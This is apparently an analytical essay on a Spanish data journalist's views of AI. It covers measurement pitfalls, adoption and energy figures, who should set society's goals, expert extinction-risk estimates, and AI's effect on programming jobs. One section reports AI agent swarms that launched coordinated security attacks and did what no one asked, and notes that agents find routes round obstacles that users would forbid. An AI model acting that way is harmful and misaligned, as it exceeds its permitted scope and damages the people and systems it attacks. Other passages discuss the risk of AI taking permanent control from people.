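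The method would work best for comparing streets, because the program would sometimes mistake men for women and women for men. Suppose it gets 10% of each sex wrong. It will report 34% women in a street where the true figure is 30%, and 50% in an evenly mixed street, where the mistakes cancel out. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 16, but the order of the streets is right. Unequal errors are worse, because if the program often mistakes women in heavy coats for men, streets photographed in winter will seem to have fewer women. Street View cars also work mostly by day, so the images would provide little information about the hours when safety matters most.

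He also suggested turning large bodies of text, such as parliamentary speeches, into structured data. A language model could read each speech and fill in a table row with the speaker, date and subject. This makes experiments cheap, but the results need checking when a subject is rare. Suppose 100 speeches in 10,000 are about water shortages, and the model correctly classifies 95% of those speeches and 95% of the rest. It will find 95 of the 100 but wrongly add 495 others, so only about one in six of the speeches it selects will be relevant. A journalist would quickly notice this by checking a sample of the selected speeches, but not by relying on the 95% figure.

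### Adoption, money and electricity

Llaneras and colleagues report that chatbots reached half of Americans in just over two years, compared with five years for the smartphone, six for the internet and more than ten for the personal computer. They note that the comparison favours chatbots, because getting online once meant installing a modem, while using a chatbot takes one click. The table gives their other main figures, some taken from TechFeed's summary.

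| Subject | Figures | Who collected the data |
|---|---|---|
| Use in Spain | 55% of internet users use generative AI | ONTSI, Spain's telecommunications observatory |
| Use by US companies | More than half pay for AI; 43% pay Anthropic and 40% pay OpenAI | Ramp, a payments company |
| Electricity used by data centres | From 415 to 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 3% of world demand | International Energy Agency |
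| Attitudes | Excited: China 83%, Spain 47%, US 33%. Nervous: Spain 52% | Ipsos, a polling company |

Ramp's data include only its own customers, who may be quicker than other firms to buy software. The electricity figures cover everything data centres do, including video streaming and email. Three per cent of world demand is modest, but data centres cluster, and in Ireland they already use about a fifth of the country's electricity.

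Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so one person can say yes to both. The Spanish figures of 47% and 52% therefore don't show that the country is split into two opposing groups, even though they add up to almost 100%. Llaneras's own position in 2024, impressed but only moderately optimistic, would fit with answering yes to both.

Investors are betting heavily that the benefits will come. According to TechFeed, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta has quadrupled since 2023, and Nvidia's market value has risen 15-fold since late 2022. By the article's calculation, $1,000 invested in Nvidia in January 2010 would now be worth more than $600,000, a return of about 47% a year, but this example uses a company already known to have succeeded. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and the article mentions fears of a bubble.

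### Who should weigh the benefits against the harms

In the 2023 essay, Llaneras argues that every technical problem has social implications, and he challenges readers to think of an exception. One of his examples is the "I/O" switch on hairdryers and old heaters, which an engineer labelled in binary, with 1 for on and 0 for off, forgetting about the people who would press it. His more serious examples include the effect of the "like" button on teenage girls and of vending machines on what people eat.

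Better design can fix a confusing switch, but it can't resolve every conflict. Llaneras asks how anyone could weigh the pleasure of swimming in the sea against the risk of drowning, or how many squirrels a child's life is worth. He also asks what today's children should give up for the people of 2100 or 22000. He writes that governing means choosing such balances, and he finds the idea of a scientist or an AI choosing them for everyone either laughable or terrifying.

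One of his examples is an education system that helps eight children in ten but does less for the other two. If it raises the eight children's scores by 10 points and doesn't change the other two's, the average gain is 8. A rival system might raise every child's score by 6. The first system has the higher average, but only the second helps the other two children. Researchers can estimate these gains, but the estimates don't settle which system a country should choose. A ministry that gives the decision to a program built to maximise the average score has already chosen the first system, perhaps without noticing.

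The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out delegation, which modern states use a great deal. Medicines agencies, for example, weigh benefits against side effects under laws that elected politicians wrote and can change. An AI system could conceivably work under similar limits. Llaneras gives a good reason to keep the choice of goals in public hands, but he doesn't explain who should make that choice or how to settle disagreements about it.

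He is equally critical of people who would ignore science. He notes that empathy and intuition could not have shown that newborn babies sleep more safely on their backs.

### Is the 10% real?

Llaneras discussed human extinction and loss of control over AI in his September 2026 column, but not in the 2023 essay or the 2024 interview. The column followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic and who accused both companies of "playing with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

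Llaneras asks whether the figure is real, and shows that it is at least not unusual among experts. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers with data from 2024, half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently take control away from people. He also cites the four scientists who shared Spain's Princess of Asturias Award in 2022 for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% or 20%, and Yoshua Bengio put it at 20% in 2023. Demis Hassabis calls it "definitely not zero and probably not negligible", and Yann LeCun thinks it is smaller than the risk from an asteroid.

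The crowd on Metaculus gives a much lower chance, 0.6%, that AI will wipe out all or nearly all of humanity before 2100. Llaneras also quotes its forecast of what would cause a catastrophe: AI 30%, nuclear war 29%, biotechnology 23% and climate change 10%. These add up to 92%, so they are best read as the probability of each cause if a catastrophe happens. A reader could easily mistake the 30% for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

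Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Hubinger spoke of extinction within ten years, while the survey also counted a permanent loss of control. Even small changes in wording can affect the answers. In their 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group only about cases in which people had failed to control AI. That outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median answer was 10%.

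Llaneras concludes that the exact number matters less than it seems. He argues that any powerful technology carries risks, as nuclear energy did, so believing that AI is powerful is enough to conclude that it carries risks too. This is an odd position for a journalist who criticises pundits for avoiding numbers, but the survey results partly support him, because people who contradict themselves by a factor of two are not giving precise estimates.

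The size of the risk still matters for deciding what to give up to reduce it. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82 million lives on average if the risk is 10%, and about 5 million if it is 0.6%. A measure that requires little sacrifice is worth taking at either level of risk. A long moratorium that caused 20 million deaths by delaying new medicines would be worth it only if the risk were 10%. Llaneras is therefore right that readers can take the danger seriously before they settle on a figure, but a government considering a moratorium has to estimate one.

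Elsewhere in his newspaper, *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?* (Pascual, 2026) presents experts who see no scientific evidence that AI could cause extinction and who think such warnings can serve particular interests. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market flotation when Hubinger wrote his post, and Axios reports that many people took it for either a blunder or marketing. But commercial motives can't explain all the warnings, since Coxon had just resigned and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

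### The case against his emphasis on benefits

Companies already spend heavily on advertising what AI can do, and users find good applications without a journalist's help. Companies don't advertise the harms, which often fall on people who never chose to use the product. If public attention is scarce, a newspaper arguably does more good by covering the dangers, which is roughly the opposite of what Llaneras advised in 2024.

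Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this objection. In *AI swarms turn on their creators*, Fernández de Lis (2026) reported a series of coordinated security attacks by groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. She described the attacks as unprecedented, and experts responded by calling for a moratorium. Llaneras's column opens with a similar concern, a swarm of agents that "did what no one had asked". He links such behaviour to the abilities that make agents useful. An agent that finds its own way round an obstacle saves its user time, but it may choose a way the user would have forbidden.

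Gonzalo (2026), in *The AI apocalypse has already begun*, objects instead that panic about losing control distracts people from present problems, including results in PISA, the international school tests, and human responsibility for what AI does. The point about responsibility applies to the swarms too, since somebody built them and gave them access to computers. School results are harder to blame on AI, because average scores in wealthy countries fell sharply in the 2022 tests, which pupils sat before ChatGPT existed.

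Llaneras could fairly reply that the uses he described to Arias, such as finding streets that women avoid, serve the public but would earn a technology company little, so journalists may well have to look for them. He also never asked anyone to ignore the dangers. In the 2023 essay he calls it naive to overlook the consequences of a technology, and in the 2026 column he includes everyday risks such as the effect of chatbots on children's education. This reply is convincing about what a data team should try, but less so about what a newspaper should cover now that agents have begun attacking computer systems.

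### Programmers as editors

Llaneras's comments on work have mostly been about programming. In 2023 he expected AI to let more people program, and imagined telling Excel aloud to convert a column to euros or calculate a weekly average. A year later he told Arias that everyone who programmed was already using AI. That was an exaggeration, since in Stack Overflow's survey that spring 62% of developers said they used it. He predicted that programmers would edit code more than write it, but would still have to read and adjust it to make sure it worked and was secure.

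The first part of that prediction has held up well. Since 2025, coding agents have been able to write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, so many people now build simple applications without writing any code themselves.

Evidence that AI made experts faster took longer to appear. In early 2025, the research group METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and allowed AI on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them time. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers returning from the first study were about 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty range included a small slowdown. Some developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid part of the benefit.

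His claim about reading code is harder to judge. The programmer Brais Moure agrees with him. In *Brais Moure, experto en programación, sobre la IA*, Delgado (2026) reports that Moure compares people who generate code with a chatbot to someone who can kick a ball and thinks he understands football. He says somebody still has to understand the problem and check that the solution works, is safe and will be easy to maintain. Moure teaches programming, so he has an interest in this being true, but security tests support his view. In 2025 the security company Veracode found flaws in 45% of the code samples that more than 100 models wrote for its tests.

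The difficulty is the volume of code. If an agent writes 2,000 lines in an hour and a careful person reads 400 in the same time, each hour of output needs five hours of reading. Programmers will increasingly have to rely on automatic tests and read closely only the parts where a mistake would do serious damage, such as payments or passwords. "Editor" is still a reasonable word for that job, even though programmers won't read all the code.

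### Beginners, and people with mixed skills

Andrés (2026) reports in *El empleo en programación y consultoría informática marca máximo histórico* that employment in programming and IT consultancy in Spain has reached a record high, despite fears of a fall. The figures, from Spain's official labour force survey, are good evidence against a general collapse, but total employment can grow while beginners lose jobs. For example, if a sector has 100,000 workers, 10,000 of them beginners, and a fifth of the beginners' jobs disappear while the rest of the workforce grows by 5%, total employment still rises to 102,500.

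Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers' employment had held steady or grown. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of the fall. But employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI also fell relative to that of their colleagues at the same firms, which makes AI a more likely cause.

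People usually learn to judge code by writing it, which creates a problem for the idea of programmers as editors. Llaneras thought AI would make new programming languages easier to learn. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a similar idea in an experiment for Anthropic, published in January 2026. They had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it do the work, so AI can help beginners learn, but only if they use it for that.

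Llaneras advises young people to combine the sciences and the humanities. He writes that engineers of his generation took business degrees to avoid ending up under a manager from business administration. Similarly, he says, data scientists who ignore the human side of their algorithms may end up working for a philosopher, but philosophers will need to know something about algorithms to get that job. He also expects AI tools to give an advantage to people who understand both.

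He offers no employment data for this. The closest support is the economist David Deming's 2017 finding that American jobs requiring both mathematical and social skills had grown strongly since 1980. But social skills differ from knowledge of philosophy or literature, and Deming's data end long before ChatGPT. The Stanford results suggest that employers now value experience, which students can't gain by choosing different courses.
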